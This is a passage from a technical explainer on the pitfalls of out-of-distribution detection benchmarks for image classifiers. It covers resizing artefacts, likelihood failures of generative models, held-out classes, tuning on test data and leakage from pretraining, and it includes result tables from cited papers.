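The detector scores an image by how far its total variation lies from the average of the training images. With a minus sign, so that higher means more ID, the score is

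s(x) = −|TV(x) − average TV of the training images|

The table compares it with MSP from an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that was 93% accurate. The figures are AUROC in percent:

| Test set | Smoothness score | Trained classifier with MSP |
|---|---|---|
| LSUN, original resizing | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet, original resizing | 90.5 | 88.3 |
| SVHN | 85.9 | 88.6 |
| LSUN, repaired | 44.1 | 87.5 |
| ImageNet, repaired | 52.8 | 87.4 |
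| CIFAR-100 | 52.1 | 85.8 |

On both faulty sets, the smoothness score beat the trained classifier. On new versions that Tack and colleagues made with a correct resizing operation, the smoothness score did no better than chance. The repaired ImageNet set also uses different classes, so resizing may not explain the whole change there. The score reached 85.9% on SVHN because house numbers differ in smoothness from photographs of animals and vehicles, and correct resizing would not remove that difference.

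The noise did not help all detectors equally. After the repair, MSP lost only 3.2 points on LSUN and 0.9 on ImageNet, so the classifier had gained little from the noise. Detectors trained without class labels lost much more. One of them, GOAD, which learns by recognising geometric changes to an image, fell from 89.3% to 78.8% on LSUN. Tack and colleagues' own method fell from 97.5% to 90.3% but remained the best of the group.

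### The same photographs, resized in four ways

Anirudh and Thiagarajan (2022), in *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring*, isolated the effect of resizing. They took 10,000 LSUN test images, shrank them with four interpolation methods from the Pillow software library, and tested the same detectors on each version. If a photograph 256 pixels wide shrinks to 32, every new pixel replaces a block of 64 old ones. Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies one of the 64 and discards the rest, which produces jagged artefacts known as aliasing. The other three methods blend many pixels. These are the FPR95 figures, in percent, for a CIFAR-10 classifier:

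| Detector | Nearest neighbour | Bilinear | Bicubic | Lanczos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 41.5 | 47.8 | 45.5 | 45.3 |
| Energy | 28.6 | 34.5 | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| Gram matrices | 1.8 | 46.2 | 49.0 | 46.3 |
| AMP | 7.1 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 14.3 |

The Gram-matrix detector records how strongly pairs of internal features occur together, which mostly describes texture. With nearest-neighbour resizing, it was almost perfect and the best of the four detectors. With any other resizing method, it failed to flag nearly half of the images, about as many as MSP. The photographs showed the same rooms and buildings each time, so its lead came entirely from the resizing artefacts. On CIFAR-100 images, which need no resizing, it did worse than the energy detector, with an FPR95 of 59.8% against 47.5%.

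AMP, Anirudh and Thiagarajan's own method, runs each image through the network several times, relative to different training images, and lowers the confidence when the predictions disagree. It was more stable than the Gram-matrix detector here, except for CIFAR-100 classifiers, where its FPR95 rose from 51.1% with nearest-neighbour resizing to between 72% and 75% with the other resizing methods.

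Naming the interpolation method is not enough to rule out the problem. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) report in *Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* that the linear interpolation common in earlier studies caused severe aliasing, whereas Pillow's bilinear method did little harm in the LSUN experiment. This is probably because Pillow averages over the whole block of pixels that each new pixel replaces, while the linear methods in some other libraries read only the few nearest pixels.

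Wang and colleagues switched to Lanczos interpolation for their own tests. Their results also suggest that low-level cues are easier to use in layers before the final output. Their detector takes its score from the layer where the image appears most unusual, which can be an early layer that responds to simple patterns. On a CIFAR-10 classifier, it improved on MSP by 6.2 points of AUROC for SVHN and 9.6 for Textures, but by only 1.0 for LSUN. Methods that use only the final output can miss even obvious differences. For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on images of a single plain colour, MSP had an AUROC of 62.7% and ODIN 51.2%, while the layered detector reached 96.7%.

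### When house numbers look more familiar than the training data

Low-level statistics can also make a detector fail. A generative model learns how common different images are and assigns each one a likelihood, and a detector can flag images with low likelihood as OOD. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) reports that the generative model Glow, trained on CIFAR-10, assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN's house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. The paper measures likelihood in bits per dimension, roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each pixel value, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits and SVHN images averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 values of an image, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number had a density about 2^3,300 times that of a typical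 CIFAR-10 image.

The same thing happened with two other kinds of generative model, and averaging five copies of Glow did not prevent it. Models trained on clothing images gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood, and models trained on faces gave house numbers a higher likelihood. The effect runs in only one direction, since a Glow trained on SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 a higher likelihood. Likelihood therefore gets CIFAR-10 against SVHN almost exactly backwards as a detection score, and Tack and colleagues list its AUROC as 8.3%.

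Nalisnick and colleagues explain the result by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two datasets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN's values vary less. For example, if a model of a single number is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the logarithm of its density at x is −x²/2 plus a constant. The −x²/2 term averages −0.5 for numbers drawn from that curve, and −0.125 for numbers that cluster more tightly around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model therefore gives the more tightly clustered numbers a higher log density on average, even though they come from a different distribution.

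For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximate formula for the gap between the average log-likelihoods of SVHN and CIFAR-10:

gap ≈ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the three colour channels. The α terms depend on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the simple distribution into which Glow transforms images. Squares cannot be negative, so SVHN gets the higher likelihood whatever weights training produces. The derivation is rough because it treats the two datasets' means as equal and approximates the likelihood around a single point. But it correctly predicts that greying an image, which moves its pixel values towards the middle, raises its likelihood. Completely uniform images had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

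Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, attribute the problem to the complexity of the image. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes one of their experiments, which started from random noise and repeatedly averaged neighbouring pixels. Likelihood was higher for the simpler images that resulted. Serrà and colleagues correct for this with a general-purpose image compressor, taking an image's compressed size as a measure of its complexity:

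score = compressed size − bits the model needs, both per dimension

Suppose a photograph of a dog takes 6.0 bits in the compressor and 3.5 in the model, while a house number takes 4.0 and 2.4. The score is the difference, 2.5 for the dog and 1.6 for the house number, so the dog ranks as more familiar. This difference measures how much the model's training on CIFAR-10 helps beyond what a generic compressor could do.

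The correction works well for SVHN but much less well for unfamiliar images of ordinary complexity, so researchers who tested only on SVHN would have concluded that it solved the problem. In Tack and colleagues' table, the correction raises Glow's AUROC from 8.3% to 95.0% on SVHN but only from 58.2% to 73.6% on CIFAR-100. For PixelCNN++, another generative model, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 rises only from 52.6% to 53.5%.

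A second remedy flags likelihoods that are too high as well as those that are too low. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, argue that training images need not lie where the density is highest, because samples from a distribution with thousands of dimensions almost never fall near its peak. Their test compares an input's likelihood with the usual range for training data, and detected the OOD set in several of the difficult cases. But like the smoothness score, it measures distance from a typical value, so it would miss an unfamiliar object in an image of typical likelihood.

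Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have the same weakness. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's complexity strongly affects the likelihoods they assign, mainly through the steps with little noise, and proposed a likelihood ratio that corrects for this.

### The case for holding out a class

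Ahmed and Courville (2019) argue in *Detecting semantic anomalies* that tests between datasets reward detectors for noticing irrelevant differences. Someone who deploys an object recogniser wants it to keep working when the camera or the compression changes, and wants a warning when the object is new. A test of CIFAR-10 against SVHN changes all of these at once, so a detector can score well by noticing any of them. The relevant differences also depend on the task. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but an object recogniser should still label it a bed.

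A baseline even cruder than total variation supports the argument. It models the colours of individual pixels in CIFAR-10 with a mixture of three bell curves, but not the relationships between neighbouring pixels. Its score is average precision, the share of flagged images that are OOD, averaged as the detector flags more and more images. A random detector would score about the share of OOD images in the test, or about 50% when the two datasets are the same size. The baseline reached 99.8% on resized LSUN and 99.0% on resized Tiny ImageNet.

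On another version of LSUN, made by cropping small patches from the photographs, the baseline scored only 58.1%. Most of those patches are nearly uniform in colour, so Ahmed and Courville suspect that they fall within CIFAR-10's distribution, as SVHN does. A detector that measured only the strength of the edges in each patch scored about 87.5%.

Their alternative is to hold out a class. For CIFAR-10, the researcher trains ten classifiers, each with a different class left out, and tests whether each one detects images from its missing class. Known and unknown images then come from the same collection and have been processed the same way. The held-out class makes up a tenth of the test images, so a random score would get an average precision of 10%. The pixel-colour baseline scored 11.2%, so the shortcut had almost disappeared. The task had also become much harder. MSP scored 34.9%, with results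 ranging from 14.1% when automobiles were the unknown class to 49.1% for deer.

Ahmed and Courville also propose finer tests with groups of similar ImageNet classes, such as twelve kinds of hound or six kinds of spider, to reflect uses like spotting a new species. On the spider group, MSP scored 21.2%, compared with 16.7% for a random score.

Holding out a class does not remove every irrelevant cue. People usually photograph ringneck snakes in someone's hand because the snakes are small, and race cars usually appear on race tracks, so a detector could respond to the hand or the track. Ahmed and Courville therefore recommend holding out each class in turn instead of using one fixed split, which makes it less likely that such a cue determines the result.

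### New classes from the same source

ImageNet-OOD applies the same principle to ImageNet-1K without retraining any classifiers. Yang and colleagues drew its 31,807 images from 637 classes of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1K comes, so both sets went through the same collection process. (Fi-ImageNet-1k also takes its OOD images from the ID source.) To avoid contamination, they removed the ID classes and all broader and narrower versions of them. They also removed every living thing, because the category tree classifies organisms inconsistently. For example, it does not list cattle under "herbivore". They then spent 20 hours choosing classes that people can tell apart from the ID ones, which ruled out pairs such as viola and violin, and another six hours checking the images. The resulting set is clean but contains no unfamiliar animals or plants, whereas NINCO has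 many.

They compared nine detectors on 13 networks. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, for six of the detectors. In the last column, the "known" images come from ImageNet-R, which shows ImageNet classes as paintings, cartoons, toys and the like:

| Detector | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
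| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

On OpenImage-O, whose photos come from a different source, ASH-B beat MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beat it by 4.3. On ImageNet-OOD both leads disappeared, and the best of the nine detectors was only 0.9 points ahead of MSP. The last column shows that the newer methods respond more to unusual style than to new kinds of object. ViM scored a new kind of object in an ordinary photo as more familiar than a known object in an unusual style 64% of the time.

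A detector could lose its lead on a harder test simply because the new classes resemble the old ones more closely. Yang and colleagues checked this by sorting images from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD by their distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K image, as measured by a network trained on a separate dataset. At equal distances, ViM, energy and another recent method, ReAct, still detected the change of style in ImageNet-R more easily than the change of class in ImageNet-OOD.

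One photo of an ostrich illustrates the effect. ViM ranked the original as more familiar than 99% of ImageNet-OOD. After Yang and colleagues zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but ViM ranked the photo as more familiar than only 61.6% of those images. MSP still ranked it above 95.3% of them.

The paper's most useful experiment tested seven detectors on five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has no familiar classes, so every AUROC should be about 50%, as it was for ImageNet-OOD. But the detectors consistently marked blurred images as OOD, and noisy images and ImageNet-R as ID. The network's structure alone was enough to separate images by their low-level statistics.

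### When a change in appearance should raise an alarm

Some deployments do need a warning about covariate shift, because a classifier may start to make mistakes on classes it knows when a camera goes out of focus or a scanner is replaced. *Using Semantic Information for Defining and Detecting OOD Inputs* (Kaur, Ji and colleagues, 2023) counts blurry and dark pictures as OOD because they are hard to label, and the introductory text *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) accepts corrupted images as OOD test data. Anirudh and Thiagarajan used heavily blurred ImageNet photos as an OOD set, and AMP detected them with an AUROC of 99.1%, which is a useful result for a system whose operators want to know about blur.

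This reply justifies sensitivity to appearance only where appearance affects the classifier's accuracy, and the newer detectors do not track that effect well. Yang and colleagues tested them on failure detection, where only correctly classified images count as ID. On a mixture of ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD, MSP had an AUROC of 76.1%, ahead of ViM at 67.1% and energy at 66.4%. MSP was also best on every other mixture they tried. The newer methods should have beaten MSP if they were reacting to the changes that cause mistakes.

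Kaur and colleagues show that detectors that depend on appearance can also miss unfamiliar images that look like the training images. They cite tests of a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds, in which the unfamiliar images showed water or land with no bird. MSP detected only 25% of these and the Gram-matrix detector 42%, because the backgrounds were like those in training. Their own method, which uses a segmentation network to separate the object from its background and then scores only the object, detected 99%. Unlike the other detectors, it needs training images with the objects marked out.

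An operator who cares about both kinds of shift needs to test each separately, for example with known objects seen through a blurred lens and new objects through a clean one. A test on house numbers changes both the objects and their appearance, so one cannot tell from its single score which change the detector responded to.

### Tests and detectors in 2025 and 2026

Recent detectors still respond to these cues. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested several, using CIFAR-10 as the base dataset and unfamiliar inputs that included flipped and deliberately altered CIFAR images, butterflies and handwritten digits. AUROC was high throughout, but the scores for the different kinds of input overlapped so much that neither a clustering method nor a trained classifier could reliably tell from them what had changed. A detector could therefore achieve a high AUROC on such a test by responding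 only to image quality.

Training on auxiliary outliers can make a detector depend more on image statistics. Wan and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier became very good at detecting ImageNet pictures in particular. It may have learned how those pictures look after they are shrunk, or what kinds of scene they show.

Despite the criticism, the standard tests have not changed much. In November 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* still listed CIFAR-10 against SVHN among the usual pairings. *Backbone-Equated Diffusion OOD via Sparse Internal Snapshots* (2026) evaluates diffusion-based detectors on twelve pairings of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, faces and textures. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the OpenOOD sets and acknowledges that its far-OOD data differ from CIFAR in low-level statistics as well as in content. It removes more than 2,500 images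 that overlap with the ID data but does nothing similar about the statistics. Researchers are still studying the question, though. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (October 2026) is about an inflated gain in OOD detection.

### A control that takes a few lines of code

Researchers can check their test sets by scoring the ID and OOD images with total variation, after all resizing and compression. This takes minutes on an ordinary computer. If the AUROC is near 50%, as it was for CIFAR-100, smoothness cannot explain a good result. If it is 86%, as it was for SVHN, a detector that scores 90% may have recognised very little of the images' content. An AUROC far below 50% is also a warning, because reversing the score turns 8% into 92%.

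Yang and colleagues' untrained network is a good second check because it covers cues that total variation doesn't capture. The researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones, runs the same detector, and reports the AUROC next to the main result.

Both checks show that a shortcut exists, but not that the detector uses it. To test this, the researcher can sort the ID and OOD images into narrow bands of total variation, draw as many ID images as OOD images from each band, and measure the detector again on this matched set. If its AUROC falls from 95% to 70%, much of the original score came from smoothness or from something that varies with it. The same matching works for average colour and compressed file size.

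## What goes wrong when a detector is tuned on the data it is tested on?

A detector tuned on its own test data scores better than it would on other unfamiliar inputs, because its settings suit that one dataset. Most detectors have settings that the developer must choose, such as the softmax temperature, the size of a small change to each image, or the network layer whose features provide the score. When training uses outliers, the developer must also decide when to stop training. The developer needs a measure of success to make these choices, and the obvious one is how well the detector rejects a proxy dataset. If the final test uses the same proxy, it no longer measures how well the detector performs on inputs it was not tuned on.

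Using separate images from the same dataset for tuning and testing stops a detector's settings from fitting individual images, but the settings can still fit the subjects, cameras and resizing method that images in a dataset tend to share.

### The two adjustments in ODIN

The best-known example is ODIN, the method of Liang and colleagues. It takes an ordinary trained classifier and makes two adjustments before reading off the maximum softmax probability. The first divides every logit by a temperature T:

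Sᵢ(x; T) = exp(fᵢ/T) / [exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_K/T)]

At T = 1 this is the usual softmax. At a very high temperature all the probabilities are nearly equal, and the largest one depends almost entirely on how far the top logit exceeds the average of the others. Suppose a classifier for dogs, cats and trucks gives a dog photograph logits of 10, 9 and 0, and an unfamiliar image logits of 4, 0 and 0. At T = 1 the top probability is 73% for the dog and 96% for the unfamiliar image, which is the wrong order, because the dog also looks rather like a cat. At T = 1,000 the top probabilities are 33.46% and 33.42%, which is the right order, because the top logit exceeds the average of the others by 5.5 for the dog and by 4 for the unfamiliar image.

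The second adjustment changes the image itself:

x̃ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

S is the top probability, and the gradient ∇ₓ measures how S changes with each pixel value. ODIN moves every pixel value by ε in whichever direction raises S. Liang and colleagues found that this usually raises S more for ID images than for OOD images, which widens the gap between them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on patches cropped from Tiny ImageNet, the two adjustments together lowered FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%.

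### How ODIN was tuned

For each OOD dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and tried ten temperatures, from 1 to 1,000, with 21 perturbation sizes, from 0 to 0.004. They kept the combination with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the rest of the same dataset, so they tuned ODIN separately for each test set. The search also included T = 1 and ε = 0, where ODIN is identical to the MSP baseline, so ODIN could never do worse than MSP on the tuning images.

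Hendrycks and colleagues objected that these settings were "tailored to each source of anomalies" and said that their own results for outlier exposure were not directly comparable. A deployed detector uses the same settings for every input, and nobody can tune it in advance on 1,000 examples of a kind of anomaly that has not yet appeared.

How much did the tuning matter? Liang and colleagues checked this for CIFAR-10 classifiers by tuning on one dataset and testing on the others. The table shows FPR95, in percent, for one of their networks, a DenseNet. (iSUN is another collection of scenes.)

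| Test set | MSP | ODIN tuned on the test dataset | ODIN tuned on cropped LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 40.7 | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| LSUN, resized | 33.6 | 4.8 | 10.4 |
| iSUN | 37.2 | 6.3 | 12.6 |

ODIN kept most of its advantage over MSP, but on three of the four sets it let through about twice as many unfamiliar images. Tuning on any of the other datasets, even on random noise, led to the same settings.

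This check covered only CIFAR-10, so their conclusion that the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant" is too broad. For the CIFAR-100 version of the same network, the best temperature was 1,000 for every set of photographs and 1 for noise. Tuning that network on noise would therefore have given a temperature that did not suit photographs.

### A third dataset

*A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (Shafaei, Schmidt and Little, 2018) proposed using three datasets instead of two. The researcher trains on the first, which is ID, and uses the second to choose the detector's settings, including its threshold. The OOD test images come from the third, which is not used for training or tuning. The researcher then repeats this with every suitable combination of datasets and averages the results.

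They ran 34 versions of over a dozen methods, each on 308 combinations, for a total of 10,472 runs. The ID datasets ranged from MNIST to STL-10, whose images have 27,648 values each, and the OOD sets included two kinds of noise. For comparison, they ran 22 versions on 46 ordinary pairs, which used the same OOD dataset for tuning and testing. The test sets had equal numbers of ID and OOD images, so guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

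A plain binary classifier trained to separate the ID dataset from the second dataset showed the clearest drop. It separated those two almost perfectly, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the third dataset replaced the second. If it still accepted nearly all the ID images, it must have detected only about 36% of the images from the third dataset. In general, the two-dataset test most overestimated the methods that had the most freedom to fit the tuning data.

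Surprisingly, measuring the pixel-by-pixel distance from an image to its nearest training image worked better on average than MSP or an ensemble of five networks. ODIN was the best method on the larger and more varied images, but its average accuracy on them was still below 80%.

These accuracies are not comparable with AUROC, because they also depend on whether a threshold chosen on one OOD set works on another. Suppose a detector scores all ID images above 0.9, noise at about 0.3 and unfamiliar photographs at about 0.7. Its AUROC is 100% against either OOD set. But a threshold of 0.5 rejects all the noise and accepts every unfamiliar photograph, so accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. Misplaced thresholds may explain some of the drop that Shafaei and colleagues found. A developer can avoid that part of the problem by setting the threshold from ID images alone, as FPR95 does.

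### Rankings that depend on the datasets

Even without tuning on OOD data, the choice of test sets can determine which method looks best. *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) compares MSP, ODIN, Mahalanobis and a new method on 16 pairs of datasets. The pairs combine three ID datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN) with seven OOD datasets, leaving out identical pairs and two pairs with many shared classes. All methods used the ResNet-34 architecture.

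They first fixed the settings in advance, with T at 1,000 and ε at 0 for ODIN. The original Mahalanobis method combines distances from several layers with weights fitted to OOD examples, so they used only the layer before the output. They then repeated the comparison with the best settings for each pair, and ran both versions again with only a tenth of the ID training data. The table shows on how many of the 16 pairs the first method had the higher AUROC:

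| Comparison | Fixed settings, all data | Fixed settings, 10% of data | Tuned, all data | Tuned, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN over MSP | 14 | 13 | 14 | 16 |
| Mahalanobis over MSP | 14 | 7 | 14 | 10 |
| Mahalanobis over ODIN | 12 | 3 | 11 | 6 |

With all the training data, Mahalanobis beat ODIN on most pairs, but ODIN won on four or five. With a tenth of the data, the order reversed. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the reversal to the covariance matrix that Mahalanobis needs, which describes how the network's features vary together and takes many examples to estimate.

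The best settings also varied. With all the CIFAR-10 training data, ODIN's best temperature was 1 or 10, depending on the OOD set, and never the 1,000 that Liang and colleagues had used for their own CIFAR-10 networks.

Two artificial examples show why no ranking of detectors can hold for every dataset. In the first, the OOD points lie far from all the ID points and from the boundary between the two ID classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from its boundary, so MSP scores every OOD point above every ID point and has an AUROC of 0%, while a detector that measures distance to the training data reaches 100%. In the second, the OOD points lie close to the boundary, near a few stray ID points. MSP reaches 100% and the distance detector only 32.5%. The classifiers label every ID test point correctly in both examples, so ID accuracy can't be used to choose between the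 detectors.

The real comparison counts wins but ignores their size. Six of the 16 pairs also use the resized LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images in which Tack and colleagues found artificial noise, so some of the wins may reflect how well a method detects resizing faults. But the test images stayed the same when the result reversed with less training data, so those faults alone don't explain the reversal.

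### What an average hides

Papers often average such results over several test sets, which can hide a complete lack of progress on the hard ones. In the main results of Liang and colleagues, the CIFAR-100 DenseNet was tested on two kinds of noise and five sets of cropped or resized photographs. ODIN lowered the average FPR95 over these seven sets from 81.6% to 24.8%. On CIFAR-10, which they tested separately, it lowered FPR95 from 81.8% to 81.4%. Including CIFAR-10 in the average would raise ODIN's figure only to 31.9%, which would still look like a large improvement.

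Including easy test sets in an average can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose one detector has AUROCs of 99%, 99%, 99% and 60% on four test sets, and another has 95%, 95%, 95% and 70%. The first has the higher average, 89.25% against 88.75%, but the second is the better choice for a system that will mostly receive inputs like those in the fourth set.

Recent work shows the same pattern. *OODD* (2025) presents a method that builds up a dictionary during testing, and adds it to MCM, an existing detector for ImageNet-1K. FPR95 changed as follows, in percent:

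| Test set | MCM | MCM with the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.9 | 2.2 |
| SUN | 37.6 | 21.5 |
| Places | 44.7 | 44.8 |
| Textures | 57.8 | 30.7 |
| Average | 42.7 | 24.8 |

The average fell by 18 points, but nothing improved on Places, where AUROC dropped from 89.8% to 87.1%. For anyone whose unfamiliar inputs will be scenes, the rows for individual datasets are more useful than the average in the last row.

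### Training on the test set or its source

Some methods go beyond tuning and train on the test images themselves. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection by Maximum Classifier Discrepancy*, Yu and Aizawa (2019) give a network two output layers that each predict the class. They train both layers to classify labelled ID images correctly. A second loss, computed on unlabelled images that may be ID or OOD, pushes one layer towards equal probabilities and the other towards a single confident choice. Training on the labelled images keeps the two layers' outputs similar on ID inputs, so they differ mainly on OOD inputs. The size of the difference is the OOD score.

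The unlabelled images made up all or part of the test set. For CIFAR-100 against resized Tiny ImageNet, the method reached an AUROC of 99.6%, compared with 90.7% for ODIN. But ODIN used only 1,000 images from the OOD dataset, and it used them only to choose two numbers.

Yu and Aizawa defend the setting as realistic because applications can easily collect unlabelled images from their users. This is reasonable for a photo service that can gather a month of uploads and then sort them, but not for a robot that must react to each object the first time it sees it. Even for the photo service, a test on the following month's uploads would better measure how the detector will perform once it is running.

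A less obvious leak occurs when the auxiliary outliers and the test images are different pictures from the same source. *Learning Hyperspherical Time–Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni, May 2026) prevents this by drawing the two from separate groups of datasets. Its benchmark contains 158 datasets of measurements over time, such as heartbeats, sounds and body movements. Each dataset takes a turn as the ID data. Datasets with the same type of signal as the ID data count as near-OOD, and all others count as far-OOD. When the test uses near-OOD data, the auxiliary outliers come only from the far-OOD group, and vice versa.

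They argue that with overlapping sources a network could memorise the signature of a test dataset, which would inflate its AUROC, but they do not measure by how much. OpenOOD's fixed splits separate the classes, but this does not prevent the problem. Wan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-100 classifier with ImageNet outliers, and it detected ImageNet pictures of other classes far better than any other test images.

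Under the strict partition, auxiliary outliers made little difference to the main method of Lunardi and colleagues. On datasets with several measurement channels, adding them lowered FPR95 from 6.1% to 4.9% for near-OOD data but raised it from 3.3% to 4.2% for far-OOD data. Ordinary outlier exposure did badly, accepting 76% of the near-OOD examples, compared with 63% for MSP without any outliers.

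The original version of outlier exposure, by Hendrycks and colleagues, kept auxiliary and test data disjoint, although Lunardi and colleagues also state that it allowed them to overlap. The new partition is stricter because it separates whole groups of datasets.

Even with this partition, the auxiliary outliers and the test outliers both contain copied channels. Every OOD series must have the same number of channels as the ID data to fit the network, so a series with too few has its channels copied. A network that learned to detect identical channels could reject many test series without learning anything about heartbeats or sounds.

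### Classes seen in pretraining

A model may have learned about the "unseen" classes before anyone chose a test set. CLIP, for example, learned to match pictures with captions from a very large collection of both. To use it as a classifier, a developer lists the class names, and the model picks the one that best matches the picture. If the list contains only pets, a hedgehog is OOD for the task, but CLIP has probably learned from many photographs captioned with the word "hedgehog".

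The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) calls it information leakage when a detector has already learned about the data it is tested on. The usual test sets show common objects, so they inevitably overlap with what CLIP has learned. Some detectors also use prompts containing "no" or "not", and the survey warns that these detectors may identify the out-of-distribution object directly instead of inferring that it is unfamiliar. The leak can also lower a detector's score, because a model may use what it already knows to place an unfamiliar object in one of the listed classes.

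A similar problem affects tests of covariate shift. ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures, was meant to test how classifiers handle unexpected damage such as blur. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that web-scale training data already contain blur, JPEG artefacts and most of the other corruptions. Recent models score close to the maximum on such tests, but it is unclear whether they generalise better or saw the distortions in training. Li and colleagues therefore designed six distortions intended to be unfamiliar even to models trained on web data. The best models now match or beat the best human observers on these, which suggests that exposure does not explain all of their robustness.

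There is little evidence on how much exposure to the test classes inflates OOD detection scores. Measuring this directly would require training the same large model twice, with and without those classes, which is expensive. The closest evidence comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues, who compared NINCO classes inside and outside ImageNet-21K. Better general features seem to have mattered more than having seen the particular classes. However, ImageNet-21K is much smaller than the datasets used to train CLIP, so the result may not hold for models like CLIP.

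The survey recommends more specialised test images, such as tissue slides and satellite photographs. These are less likely to overlap with web data, but they look so unlike pictures of pets that a detector could reject them by colour and texture alone. Ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects would be a better test, such as photographs of products that went on sale after the model's training data were collected.

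Using knowledge from pretraining can also be defended as fair. If a company builds its pet classifier on CLIP, the deployed system will be able to recognize hedgehogs, and a test that removed this ability would underestimate the system. ODIN's tuning, by contrast, relied on samples that no deployed detector would have. This defense holds only for inputs that the web covers well. A high score on hedgehogs and bicycles is little evidence that the detector will catch a new disease or a fault in a new sensor, so developers should report results for well-known and truly new objects separately.

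### Which data to use at each stage

A detector may use any information it will also have in deployment, but the final test needs unfamiliar inputs that have not influenced any earlier decision, even an informal one. For example, a researcher who sees a poor test result, changes the temperature and runs the test again has used the test set for tuning.

| Stage | Data to use | Data to keep out |
|---|---|---|
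| Pretraining | Any data the deployed model will also have learned from, with a note of known overlaps with the test classes | The test images themselves |
| Training on outliers | A varied auxiliary dataset | Any source that also supplies OOD test images |
| Choosing the temperature, perturbation, layer or stopping point | Held-out ID images, distorted ID images, and a proxy dataset reserved for tuning | Every OOD test set, including its unused images |
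| Setting the threshold | Held-out ID images | OOD test images |
| Final test | New ID images and several OOD datasets, with a separate result for each | All images and OOD sources from the earlier stages |

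## How are proxy datasets for testing chosen and built?

Most researchers borrow an existing dataset. They can also hold out some of the training classes, choose classes by their distance from the training classes in a concept hierarchy, or search the source of the ID images for pictures that fit none of the classes. Each method avoids some of the faults described so far and leaves others in place:

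| Construction | What it controls | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing a whole dataset | Little beyond the class names, but it works with any trained classifier | Known objects in the images; differences in camera, resizing and compression |
| Holding out classes | How people collected and processed the images | The classifier needs retraining and has fewer classes to learn |
| Selecting by distance in a hierarchy | Similarity of meaning | Known objects in the images; similarity of appearance |
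| Mining the ID source | Collection, processing and, with careful checking, content | Few images, nearly all of them look-alikes |

### Borrowing a whole dataset

Researchers often choose datasets out of habit and convenience. Recalcati, Garcea and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Realistic Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reviewed 63 papers from 2015 to 2021 and found CIFAR-10 in 87% of them, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in 57% each, and MNIST in 56%. These datasets are easy to obtain and process, and reusing them lets researchers compare new results with old ones.

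Recalcati and colleagues give the example of a scene classifier trained on Places365 that labelled an ImageNet photo of an alp "mountain" and a photo of a mountain tent "campsite". Both photos are OOD by class name, yet any user would accept both answers. They therefore sorted ImageNet's classes by meaning into ID, near-OOD and far-OOD for a Places365 classifier, and found that the choice of benchmark changed the ranking of detectors. Sorting whole classes still cannot deal with incidental contamination, such as a dog photo that also shows a kitchen. The problem is severe for this pair of datasets because nearly every ImageNet photo shows some kind of scene.

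### OpenOOD

*OpenOOD* and its version 1.5 are the best-organised form of borrowing. They fix the datasets, the images to remove and the images to use for tuning, so that everyone runs the same test. Version 1.5 has these groups:

| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
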